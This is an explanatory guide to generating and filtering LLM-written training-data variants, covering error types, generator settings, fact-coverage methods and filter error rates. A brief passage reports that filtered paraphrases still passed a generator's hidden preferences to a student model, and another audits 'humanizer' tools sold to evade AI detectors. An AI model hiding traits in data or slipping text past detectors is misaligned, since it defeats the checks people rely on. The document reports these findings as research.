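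*It's All Training* describes another way to produce variety, which the researchers used to build a collection called SYNTH. The seeds are mostly Wikipedia passages, and the main part of the collection consists of questions and answers about them, with about 100 questions per passage. Before each question is generated, a program picks random values for up to six constraints.

| Constraint | Possible values |
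|---|---|
| Type of question | Information retrieval, problem-solving, analytical, comparative, predictive, integrative |
| Complexity | Simple, moderate, complex |
| Person asking | Expert, professional, informal reader |
| Expected result | Positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%), ambiguous (5%) |
| Language | One of the languages in the collection |
| Style, in a recent part of the collection only | Direct, indirect, oral |

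One model writes a question that is about the passage and fits all the values. Another model then answers it and explains its reasoning, using the passage and the most similar other passage in the seeds. The second passage gives the model more varied material for its answers, but for Marlow it could also lead the generator to attach the date from one statement to an event from another.

The nine styles change how a text reads, while the six constraints mostly change who is asking and what they want to know. Even without language and style, the constraints allow 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 combinations. The constraints also provide the practice with requests that Jang and colleagues found so useful for retrieval. But some values don't suit plain facts. A predictive question about Marlow's release date invites speculation, and a comparative one needs a rival product that the seeds may not mention.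 The developer should remove such values before the program starts drawing them.

When the program draws several values at once, it can keep errors traceable by recording the values behind each question. The developer can then count the errors by question type or complexity.

### Why rotating prompts gave narrow output

The SYNTH researchers chose this design after trying a simpler one, in which they prompted a single large model with a rotating set of instructions. They report that its questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. Their explanation is that when the instructions don't specify what to vary, a model varies whatever is easiest. It might swap "when" for "on what date" and still write every question as a polite sentence of a dozen words from a well-informed adult. Rotating the instructions doesn't change this much if they all leave the same choices to the model.

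The random draw, rather than the model, determines those choices, so a question from an expert has to differ from one by an informal reader. The researchers also trained the question writer to follow the constraints. They used a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to help collect examples of passages, constraints and matching questions, then fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on them.

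They give no figures for the narrowing, so it is hard to tell how bad it was. Rotating prompts clearly have some use. When Pulivarthi and colleagues added rewrites in their nine styles to the texts about invented companies, a 7-billion-parameter student answered 27.4% of questions correctly, compared with 13.6% after training on the original texts alone.

The Marlow developer can test for narrowness by generating 20 variants of a few seeds with each method and calculating ROUGE-L for every pair of variants from the same seed. A lower average means more varied wording. Fine-tuning a model to write the questions would be excessive, since the SYNTH researchers made 7,267 calls to Gemini just to prepare the training examples for theirs, and Marlow needs only 4,000 variants. Drawing the constraints at random and writing them into an ordinary prompt costs almost nothing, although the researchers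 don't report how well that works without the fine-tuning.

### Questions that should not get a confident answer

A fifth of SYNTH's questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers included them because questions written from a passage normally have an answer in that passage. A student that trains only on these never sees a question it should decline, and learns to answer everything. If half of Marlow's 4,000 variants were questions, the same proportion would make 400 of this kind. Among them might be:

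- "How has Marlow changed since it came out in 2019?" (The answer should correct the year.)
- "What does Marlow have for breakfast?" (It should explain that Marlow is a program.)
- "When did it come out?" (It should ask what the user means.)
- "How soon will the support desk reply?" (It should admit that it does not know.)

The last of these needs a different check from the other variants. The seed about the support desk gives no reply time, so "I don't know" is consistent with it. But if another of the 200 seeds includes the fact that the desk replies within two days, the variant teaches the student to deny knowing a fact the developer wants it to know. The developer therefore has to compare each refusal with all 200 seeds.

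### Settings and costs

One of the main choices is whether to request variants one at a time or in batches. Suppose the Marlow prompt has 300 tokens of instructions, another invented number, and each seed and each variant has 22 tokens. Requesting one variant per call sends the instructions 4,000 times and uses about 1.38 million tokens, including the variants. Requesting all 20 variants of a seed at once takes only 200 calls and about 152,000 tokens. At the price the *Self-Instruct* researchers paid in 2022, the first method costs $28 and the second $3. The difference hardly matters for Marlow, but it would for a collection the size of SYNTH, which has almost 80 billion tokens.

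In a batch, the generator also has its earlier variants in context. This helps it avoid repeating itself, but if it mistakenly writes "May" in the third variant, it could copy the error into the next seventeen. Separate calls prevent this copying, but they may produce the same sentence several times. *Self-Instruct* took a middle course by including two generated instructions among the eight in each prompt, to promote diversity. For restating facts, separate calls with a different style or set of constraints each time seem safer, because the program supplies the variety and the generator doesn't need its earlier variants. This is a judgement, since none of these projects compared the two approaches.

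*Temperature* controls how often the generator picks a less likely token. A temperature of T changes a token's probability from p to a value proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the generator reaches the month and gives the correct token, "March", a probability of 0.95 and "May" 0.05. At a temperature of 1, it writes "May" in 5% of variants on average. That rate falls to 1.5% at 0.7 and rises to 12% at 1.5. At 0, the generator always picks the most likely token, which prevents this kind of error but makes repeated calls with the same prompt return much the same text. The setting applies to every token, so raising it to get fresher wording also produces more wrong months.

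*Self-Instruct* used a temperature of 0.7 to write new instructions and 0 to write the instances. The Marlow developer can do something similar by having the program pick the style at random and the generator write at a low temperature.

The researchers also used a presence penalty of 2 when generating instructions, which would be dangerous here. The penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, which pushes the generator towards new topics. In effect, it divides the odds of a used token by about 7.4 (e²). Once the first variant in a batch had mentioned "March", the odds of "March" in the example would fall from 19:1 to about 2.6:1, and the probability of "May" would rise from 5% to 28%. A generator that is supposed to repeat the same facts should not have this penalty.

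A larger generator needs more computation per token. Pulivarthi and colleagues estimate that generating text takes two operations per parameter for each token. On that basis, having a 120-billion-parameter model rewrite the texts about invented companies took 75 petaFLOPs (75 × 10¹⁵ operations). Training the student on the enlarged set took another 123 petaFLOPs, compared with 20 for training on the original texts alone. A 3-billion-parameter generator would have needed about 2 petaFLOPs for the rewriting instead of 75.

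A larger generator did not improve the students that Lee and colleagues trained. *It's All Training* cites a 2025 DatologyAI report in which generators larger than about 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns for a fixed amount of computing. For SYNTH, Gemini wrote 133 million tokens of examples, and smaller models trained on them wrote the rest of the collection, about 600 times as much text.

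The Marlow developer needs only 88,000 tokens of variants, so they can afford a large model and should choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a trial batch.

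## The errors generators make and how often

The Marlow developer has to decide what counts as a mistake before testing which generator makes the fewest on a trial batch. The table shows the main kinds, using a few extra seeds, which are invented like the rest of the example.

| Error | Seed | Faulty variant | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number, date or name | Marlow came out on 3 March 2026. | Marlow came out on 3 May 2026. | The seed |
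| Reworded quotation | Each chat opens with "How can I help?" | Each chat opens with "What do you need?" | The seed |
| Lost qualifier | Marlow usually replies within ten seconds. | Marlow replies within ten seconds. | The seed |
| Lost negation | Marlow does not store voice recordings. | Marlow stores voice recordings. | The seed |
| Dropped detail | Marlow came out on 3 March 2026, and users should report its faults to the support desk. | Marlow came out on 3 March 2026. | The seed, if the prompt asked for a full paraphrase |
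| Coarsened date | Marlow came out on 3 March 2026. | Marlow came out in early 2026. | The seed |
| Added claim | Users should report faults to the support desk. | Users should report faults to the support desk, which answers within one working day. | The seed shows that the claim is unsupported, but only outside knowledge shows whether it is false |
| Right question, wrong answer | Users should report faults to the support desk. | Where should users report a fault? To the sales team. | The seed |
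| Ambiguous question, one reading silently chosen | Users should report faults to the support desk. | Who deals with problems with Marlow? The support desk. | Outside knowledge |

In the last row, "problems" could mean faults or billing disputes, and the seed covers only faults. A careful reader may notice that the question is broader than the seed, but has to know the company to tell whether it handles billing disputes elsewhere.

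Automatic checks can easily miss this kind of error. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a judge model labels each generated question-answer pair as faithful, as having an incorrect or unsupported answer, or as having an off-topic question. The Marlow pair would probably pass as faithful, because its question is on topic and its answer is right on one reading.

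### Wrong answers to invented questions

When the generator invents the question, there may be no seed to check the answer against. *Self-Instruct* gives an idea of how often an early model got such answers wrong. In 2022, one of the researchers reviewed 200 random instructions with one instance each, and judged that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was a correct and acceptable response in 58%.

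These figures imply that the instruction and input were both sound in between 71% and 79% of items. Only 54% of items were right throughout, so in 17% to 25% of cases GPT-3 wrote a usable task and then got the answer wrong. The researchers kept the data anyway, arguing that most of the faulty items had the right format or were partly correct. Only one person checked the items, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed.

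### Numbers, names and quotations

Newer models that only restate a text do much better, though their task is also easier. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) audited "humanizers", which reword AI-written text so that AI detectors classify it as human writing. It tested 11 commercial tools and an open model with 12 billion parameters that was prompted to keep every fact, number, name and quotation. A rule-based program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quotations in each source text, then looked for each item in the rewrite.

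| | Open 12B model | Commercial tools |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least one altered item | 12–19% of 90 | 35–65% of 20 |
| The same, ignoring quotations | 6–11% of 89 | 11–58% of 19 |
| Numbers and dates changed or missing | 2.0–2.8% of 247 | 4–23% of 56 |
| Names changed or missing | 0.3–1.1% of 378 | 0–35% of 23 |
| Quotations reworded | 67–78% of 18 | 73–100% of 15 |

The 12B column gives the range over four released versions of the model, three of them compressed to save memory. All four reworded most quotations despite the prompt, and 13 of the 18 quotations were statements by named people. If a Marlow seed contains a warning that users must see word for word, the developer could have the generator write a placeholder and a program replace it with the warning.

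The commercial figures are a poor guide to what a developer should expect. Customers buy these tools to get past AI detectors, and the public rankings score them on that and on closeness of overall meaning, so a tool is barely penalized for changing a date. The commercial tools rewrote essays, blog posts, marketing copy and emails, while the 12B model rewrote prose based on US federal agency documents. With only 20 eligible texts per tool, one document moves the rate by five percentage points, and the previous month's texts gave rates of 19–50%. Nine of the 15 quotations in the commercial set were not reported speech. Some of these were sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false.

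The 12B model altered a number or name in 6–11% of passages although it lost only 1–2% of these items overall. The passages contained about seven such items each, and every one was a chance to go wrong. If each item has the same probability p of being lost, independently of the others, the share of texts with at least one loss among n items is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With p at 1% and n at 7, this gives 6.8%, close to the uncompressed model's 6%. The Marlow seed has three items to get right (the name, the date and the support desk), so the same 1% error rate would put an error in about 3% of its full paraphrases.

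These rates leave out several kinds of error. The program did not check for lost hedges, such as "nearly", or for added claims. It also compared values without checking what they described. For example, one tool turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program counted the 2 as kept because "a second ride" appeared elsewhere in the text.

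Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used a broader definition. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that varied with the imagined writer's age, education, income and home area. Two other LLMs compared 40 of the complaints with all their rewrites and listed every difference in amounts, dates, order of events, responsibility, negation, certainty, the remedy requested, and the people or events involved. One found a change that could reasonably affect the outcome of the complaint in 3.3% of rewrites, and the other in 11.7%. A published error rate therefore depends heavily on which model checks the rewrites.

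### Added claims

In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked rewrites made as training data. They had an LLM turn French medical web pages into other kinds of text, such as clinical notes, and told it not to invent medical facts, values or entities. A judge model then compared 501 rewrites with their sources. It flagged invented facts in 9.0%, changed clinical relations in 3.6%, and altered negation in 1.6%. In total, it flagged 10.4% of the rewrites, some for more than one fault.

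The researchers read every rewrite the judge flagged for invented facts and confirmed that most did contain them. This check removes false positives from the count but would not find inventions the judge missed.

One rewrite that Huang and colleagues present as preserving medical content shows how easily added details can be overlooked. The source is a story told in the voice of a newborn in intensive care, who has "tubes everywhere". The rewrite, a specialist's note, specifies intubation and venous lines and adds strict bed rest. These details are plausible for such a patient, but the story does not contain them.

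The generator repeatedly invented facts when the source had little detail or was noisy, because it could expand the source into a fluent clinical history. Marlow's one-sentence seeds also have little detail, which is another reason not to ask for long variants of them.

### Lost qualifiers

Small changes in certainty are much more common than wrong numbers. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than its source. Certainty changed in 37.5–64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24–38% of the radiology paraphrases. One paraphrase presented a lung disease as the definite cause when the report had given it as a possible explanation.

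Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The measure includes slight shifts, on which human readers agreed only weakly, so a rate of 64% may overstate the share of paraphrases that would mislead readers.

Stricter prompts helped a little. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the average error rate for scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Setting the temperature to 0 raised the rate by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, even though it protects against errors such as "March" turning into "May". A low temperature may therefore suit plain dates and names but harm a hedged seed like "Marlow usually replies within ten seconds". A developer with many hedged seeds should compare settings before generating the full batch.

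Changing a single word can make a variant false. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives the example of a mineral sample with "roughly 1.5 percent" water by weight. If the true figure is 1.49%, changing "roughly" to "exactly" makes a true statement false. In the same paper, Gemma 4 31B rewrote passages with instructions to retain all factual statements and qualifications. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible shift in meaning in 20, not counting the changes Kaliutau planted deliberately. However, the prompt also told the model to reword every sentence but one, so it had little freedom to keep wording that the meaning depended on, and the review counted possible shifts as well as clear ones.

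Summaries often leave out the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, three of the models stated the results too broadly in 26–73% of cases. A similar error about Marlow would be shortening "Marlow can translate short emails from French" to "Marlow can translate French".

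### Dropped details and how to keep them

Omissions are harder to count, since a variant may leave something out on purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, therefore checked whether each fact in a document appeared anywhere in all the text a generator had written from it. They used Wikipedia articles and tested two established methods. WRAP rewrites a passage in four styles, while Nemotron-CC uses five prompts, which ask for things like question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts. Neither method specifies which facts from the passage the generator should include.

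The researchers read 200 facts that had gone missing and found three recurring patterns:

- **Minor names.** The generator left out people, organisations and places that the article mentioned only rarely.
- **Rows of lists and tables.** It might ask about an award in general but skip who won it in which year.
- **Precise dates.** A day and month often shrank to a year.

Their own method, Atomic-Fact-Conditioned Synthesis (AFCS), takes the choice of facts away from the generator:

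1. A model extracts individual facts from the article, using separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose. It stores each fact with the words that support it.
2. The same model checks each fact against the source, and the program discards unsupported ones.
3. The model writes training texts from each remaining fact and its surrounding context. These can be summaries, rewrites, continuations of a passage, or questions whose answer is the extracted value.

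The prompt for questions also guards against two other errors in the Marlow table. If the answer is a full date, the question must ask for a full date. If the fact comes from a list or table, the question must include the year, position or other detail that singles out one entry, so that it is less likely to be ambiguous.

A judge model measured coverage, counting a fact as present only if a reader could recover the exact claim. "Early 2026" would not count if the original date was 3 March 2026. The researchers agreed with the judge on 96 of the 100 decisions they reviewed. AFCS covered 85.1% of the facts, compared with 73.0% for WRAP and 77.0% for Nemotron-CC.

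| Facts covered | AFCS | WRAP | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with 1–19 facts | 90.3% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Articles with 20–99 facts | 88.9% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Articles with 100 or more facts | 82.5% | 61.2% | 66.5% |
| Facts in lists and tables | 82.3% | 72.9% | 78.8% |
| Minor names | 83.6% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Precise dates | 80.8% | 72.5% | 78.1% |

The number of facts in an article affected coverage more than their type did. WRAP covered each of the three supposedly vulnerable types about as well as facts in general, and Nemotron-CC covered them slightly better. But WRAP missed almost two in five facts in articles that had 100 or more.

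Extracting facts also introduces errors. In a sample of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and verifiable in the source (precision), and the extractor found 87.6% of the verifiable facts (recall). For lists and tables, recall was 82.4%, compared with 48.7% with a single general-purpose prompt. A wrong fact that gets past the check can spread to several texts, as a mistake in a seed would.

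Wang, Zhang and colleagues then trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The table shows the models' accuracy on four sets of factual questions.

| Test | Model size | Before training | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7B | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| PopQA | 7B | 23.1% | 25.7% | 26.4% | 29.8% |
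| HotpotQA | 7B | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| SimpleQA | 32B | 5.9% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 32B | 5.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| PopQA | 32B | 29.2% | 32.5% | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| HotpotQA | 32B | 34.5% | 35.1% | 34.6% | 35.4% |

AFCS had the best score every time, with the largest gains on PopQA. Most of that advantage came from obscure subjects. On subjects whose pages had at least 10,000 views a month, the 7B model did slightly better with Nemotron-CC than with AFCS. Training the 7B model on the original articles beat both WRAP and Nemotron-CC on SimpleQA Verified and HotpotQA, so rewriting whole passages did not always improve scores.

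Better coverage probably explains part of the gain. In a version of AFCS that generated only questions and answers, using half the facts for the same amount of training cut the 7B model's PopQA score from 27.0% to 24.8%. The check in step 2 contributed little, since removing it lowered no score by more than 0.22 points. This may be because a model checking its own extractions overlooks many of its mistakes.

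Marlow's seeds are so short that extracting facts from them mostly means splitting sentences. The developer could make ten variants from "Marlow came out on 3 March 2026" and ten from "Users should report Marlow's faults to the support desk". Each variant then has one required fact, and omitting it is always an error. Extraction would help more if the seeds were manual pages with tables of limits and settings.

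### Why a rate from one project does not fit another

The error rate can depend heavily on the generator. Huang and colleagues gave 19 generator configurations the same rewriting task, and a judge model scored how well each preserved the medical content. Scores ranged from 1.94 to 4.54 out of 5. Model size did not reliably predict the score. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 4.32, slightly above the 4.22 of a GPT-OSS model with 120 billion.

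The generator that is best at avoiding one error can be bad at avoiding another. When Huang and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score for not inventing facts rose from 4.44 to 4.69, but its score for preserving content fell from 4.36 to 3.84. Its rewrites also shrank from 72% of the source's length to 32%, and shorter rewrites give a model fewer chances to invent facts but leave out more of the source.

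Error rates also depend on the subject. In the paraphrasing tests by Belem and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the certainty of 60% of scientific findings, the second-worst result of the five models, but only 24% of radiology sentences, the best result. A developer who chose a generator using only the scientific test would have passed over the model that did best on radiology.

Longer texts give the generator more facts to get wrong or leave out, as the formula and the AFCS results show. But the error rate can still be lower for longer texts if researchers count errors per claim instead of per text. When Belem and colleagues moved from single sentences to whole documents, they found certainty changes in 15–25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in radiology reports. The document tests included summarising and simplifying, and used a different judging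 procedure, so length may not explain the drop.

If the Marlow developer used one of these rates anyway, they would expect 132 faulty variants among the 4,000 using the lower of Priest's two figures, or 2,560 using the highest paraphrasing rate from Belem and colleagues. Only checking the Marlow variants themselves can narrow that range.

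## Filtering the variants automatically

The Marlow developer could pay people to compare all 4,000 variants with their seeds, but programs can do much of that work first. Suppose that 400 variants are faulty (another invented number). A filter should reject as many of those as possible and keep the 3,600 sound ones. The fastest filters compare only characters and words, and can check the whole batch in seconds. The most expensive filters call a language model at least once per variant, so it makes sense to run them last, on the variants that passed the other filters.

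### Format, duplicates and overlap

A short program can reject variants that are empty, cut off mid-sentence or far from the requested length, and can delete exact duplicates. If the prompt asks for a fixed structure, the program can also reject variants that don't follow it. These checks catch generation failures but almost no factual errors.

Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, added a check on wording. They had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each sentence in their translation data. They then averaged four measures of each paraphrase's overlap with the original (shared characters, shared words, shared three-item sequences, and the number of single-character edits between the two) and kept paraphrases that scored between 0.3 and 0.95. The upper limit removes near copies, and the lower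 limit removes rewrites so loose that they have probably changed the meaning.

A variant with the wrong month falls well inside this range. If "The assistant was released in March 2026" becomes "The assistant was released in May 2026", the average is about 0.75 with three-word sequences and about 0.84 with three-character sequences.

### Numbers, names and quotations

A program can also search each variant for the facts it has to contain. The checker that Wang and colleagues built for their audit of "humanizers" follows these rules:

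- **Numbers and dates** must keep their value but can change form, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million". Rounding counts as a change, and so does a new unit, even if the conversion is exact.
- **Names of people and organisations** survive if the rewrite has the full name, the surname, a standard acronym or another distinctive part of the name.
- **Quotations** of three words or more must reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation.

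Two AI systems tested the checker, and no human did. The assistant that had written the checker tested it on 40 pairs of texts and found a precision of 1.00 (every change the checker flagged was real) and a recall of 0.95 (the checker flagged 95% of the real changes). A different system then audited 20 pairs and agreed with 26 of 31 flags, a precision of 0.84, and found a recall of 0.93. Two of the five disputed flags were for exact conversions, such as "two decades" to "twenty years".

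That recall covers only the kinds of item on the checker's list. The variant "Marlow stores voice recordings" passes because it contains every name and number in the original, "Marlow does not store voice recordings". The checker also missed a misspelling of Champlain Towers South, because its list has no category for buildings.

For Marlow, a plain text search can reject any variant that lacks the exact phrase "3 March 2026" or "support desk", which catches the wrong month and the sales team. It can also reject any variant with a number that its seed lacks. This catches "within one working day", but it also rejects some variants that use "one" harmlessly.

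### Why embedding similarity fails as a fact check

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on related subjects get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point the same way. Many pipelines keep a variant if its similarity to the seed is above a threshold. This is fast, takes little compute, and removes off-topic variants, but a variant with one wrong fact is still on topic and can pass the filter.

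*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tests this with FOF-Bench, a set of 8,327 items. Each item has an original text, a near copy with one false fact, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. In one item, the original describes charged particles near a magnesium surface, and the near copy changes the metal to beryllium. The embedding model rated the false copy as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of items. The average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the false copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. With this model, a similarity threshold of 0.80 would accept a typical example of either kind, while a threshold of 0.90 would accept the typical false copy and reject the typical faithful rewrite.

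The rewrites were much longer than the texts they were compared with, though. They averaged 574 words, while the originals and near copies averaged 116, so the model may have been reacting to length and padding as well as to wording. The gap was almost twice as large for the most expanded quarter of the rewrites as for the least expanded quarter. Even the least expanded quarter includes rewrites more than three times as long as the original, so the figure for paraphrases of equal length could be well below 99.58%.

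Length is only part of the explanation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants, one stating that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

Retraining helped in part. Adeola trained the model on 66,610 similar items to place the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the false copy, and the share it ranked correctly rose from 0.42% to 29.37%. The retrained model also penalised omissions, which is appropriate when a variant should paraphrase the whole seed, but not when it is a question about half of it. The model still gave a high score (0.89) to a football summary with false claims about a player and drugs, apparently because the names matched.

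Liu and colleagues, who made 25 versions of each survey question, described a pipeline in October 2026 that filters rewordings with a similarity threshold and a second check. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the rewordings, and each needed a similarity of at least 0.80 to the original, measured with embeddings from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B then read each rewording that passed, together with the original answer options, and replied yes or no to whether the options made sense as answers. This second check catches rewordings that no longer fit the options, which can easily happen because some of the survey questions are sentence fragments that the options complete.

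However, the prompt for the second check leaves out the original question. If a rewording turned "should the government do more" into "should the government do less", the options would still make sense, and the similarity would probably still be high. A later step that swapped in synonyms produced 20 of the 25 versions, and the researchers describe only the similarity test for that step. One of those versions asks people to "elect the statement" nearest to their views.

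### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate how likely this is for a given pair of texts. They are usually much smaller than a chatbot, so it is practical to run one twice on each variant, once in each direction. The two directions catch different errors, as the main Marlow seed shows.

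| Variant | Does the seed entail it? | Does it entail the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| Release date changed to 3 May | No | No |
| Claim added about reply times | No | Yes |
| Support desk left out | Yes | No |

A full paraphrase should pass the entailment check in both directions. If the prompt allowed omissions, only entailment from source to output matters. *VWEN* (2026), which describes a small model for paraphrasing Vietnamese, uses a filter that requires an entailment probability of at least 0.80 in both directions for paraphrases, but only from source to output for summaries. A question is neither true nor false, so the developer has to merge it with its answer before running the check. For example, "Where should users report a fault? To the sales team" becomes "Users should report faults to the sales team".

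*ALEE* (2026) uses the same test to check that an altered sentence has changed in meaning. Its researchers plant errors in sentences to test embedding models, and they discard an altered sentence if the NLI model still finds entailment in both directions, or gives entailment a probability above 0.8 in either one. A developer could use this method to make errors for testing a filter, but the rule would discard errors that only add a claim, because the altered text still entails its seed.

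NLI models make plenty of mistakes. When the one in *VWEN* labeled a pair as having no entailment in either direction, it was wrong about half the time, so the researchers had an LLM confirm those pairs before using them as examples of changed meaning. A filter can be wrong in half of its rejections and still keep most of the sound variants. If it caught 360 of Marlow's 400 faulty variants, it would also reject 360 of the 3,600 sound ones, or 10%.

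*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports much worse results for both embeddings and entailment, in tests on answers that models had written from supplied documents. For each method, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the unfaithful answers, then counted how many faithful ones it also rejected. When the errors were artificial, made by swapping in the answer to a different question, a combination of embedding, entailment and word-level scores rejected no faithful answers. When ChatGPT had written the errors, the same combination rejected every faithful answer, as did the embedding score and the entailment score when used alone. A stronger combination of two NLI models rejected 57%.

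Other evidence is more favourable to entailment. Adeola cites a 2022 comparison by Nikolay Babakov and colleagues in which an entailment-based measure agreed best with human judgements of whether a rewrite had kept its content. One-sentence seeds may also be easier to check than long documents. Sinha's results still give the developer a reason to test any filter on the generator's own mistakes, because a useless filter can look perfect when tested on crude planted errors.

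### Comparing claims and answering again

A language model can do the comparison more like a human reader. The prompt contains the seed and the variant, with instructions to list each claim in the variant and find the words in the seed that support it. For the faulty variant about reply times, the model should list three claims and find no support for "answers within one working day". To catch omissions, it then has to look for each of the seed's claims in the variant. The AFCS method from the previous section checks its extracted facts against the source in a similar way.

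Many pipelines use a single verdict instead. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini reworded test questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each rewording kept the original's meaning, assumptions and answer. The researchers kept a rewording only if the judges agreed and an NLI model scored it above 0.75 in both directions.

Sinha tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on the ChatGPT errors where the embeddings had failed. It wrongly rejected only 7% of faithful answers, but it caught only 67% of unfaithful ones. The methods it beat were set to catch about 95%, so the comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o-mini. When Sinha loosened the embedding threshold to catch 67%, the embeddings still rejected about 78% of faithful answers.

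The judge's prompt can target known errors. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), one judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded anything at or below 0.95. A second judge then rescored the whole set, including the rejects. For texts with negative statements, the researchers told the second judge to watch for reversed sentiment and for hedges that softened the statement. A Marlow judge could get similar instructions about "usually" and "not". The paper shows a limit of any content check. Paraphrases that passed the filter still transferred the generator's liking for dolphins or eagles to the student model, though the texts were about other things or expressed the opposite view.

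When a variant is a question with an answer, the developer can hide the answer and have a model answer the question again using only the seed. If the variant's answer is "the sales team" and the new one is "the support desk", the program rejects the variant. Comparing two short answers is easier than judging a whole passage. The method can also catch questions the seed doesn't answer, such as how fast the desk answers, because a model that is allowed to reply "the seed does not say" should do so. It is less reliable on ambiguous questions, such as who deals with "problems with Marlow", because a second model may well choose the same reading as the first and give the same answer.

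### How many errors remain

The share of faulty variants that a filter rejects is its *catch rate*, c, and the share of sound variants that it rejects is its *false rejection rate*, f. Let e be the share of faulty variants before filtering. Out of N variants, eN are faulty, and e(1 − c)N of those pass. The other (1 − e)N are sound, and (1 − e)(1 − f)N of them pass. The *residual error rate* is the faulty share of everything that passes:

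$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

If the Marlow filter has a catch rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5%, it rejects 360 of the 400 faulty variants and 180 of the 3,600 sound ones. The remaining 40 faulty variants and 3,420 sound ones pass, so 1.16% of the 3,460 variants that pass are faulty. The table compares this with the results for three of the filters that Sinha tested on ChatGPT's errors, assuming they would perform as well on Marlow as they did on those errors.

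| Filter | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Variants that pass | Faulty among them | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 3,460 | 40 | 1.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% | 3,480 | 132 | 3.8% |
| Two NLI models | 93.2% | 57% | 1,575 | 27 | 1.7% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 94.9% | 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The embedding filter has the highest catch rate, but every variant it keeps is an error. A catch rate is meaningless without the false rejection rate, because a filter that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The NLI pair rejects more than half of the sound variants but leaves a cleaner set than the judge. Generating Marlow variants costs a few dollars, so the developer could make twice as many and accept the loss, provided the filter does not reject one kind of sound variant much more often than others.

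The residual rate also depends on the generator. The formula is simpler when written as odds, the number of faulty variants per sound one:

$$\text{odds after filtering} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

The example filter multiplies the odds that a variant is faulty by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, whatever the odds were before. If half of the variants had been faulty instead of a tenth, 9.5% of those the filter kept would be faulty. To use either formula, the developer needs measured values of c and f, which come from an audit ("Checking a sample by hand").

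### Two filters and shared blind spots

Suppose the developer adds a second filter that also has a 90% catch rate. If its misses are independent of the first filter's, it catches 36 of the 40 remaining faulty variants, leaving 4. If it misses exactly the variants that the first one missed, all 40 survive. The second filter's usefulness depends on its catch rate on the errors that got past the first, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100% even if its overall catch rate is 90%.

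The same reasoning applies when one model both generates and verifies the variants. Some of its errors are accidents of sampling. If it wrote "May" because the sampler happened to pick a token with 5% probability, it will probably detect the mismatch when it compares the variant with the seed. This tends to be a *scattered error*, which appears in only one variant. Other errors come from how the model interprets the seed. A model that treats "usually" as filler may drop it from all 20 variants, a *systematic error*, and then approve all 20 because it detects no difference. The 40 surviving errors could therefore be every variant of two seeds rather than being spread thinly across the batch.

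In two tests of the fact checker that Wang and colleagues built, the AI system that had written the program found no false flags, and a different system disputed 5 of 31. This is weak evidence that the first system was too lenient, because the samples were small and contained different texts, but the researchers also thought its result was probably optimistic.

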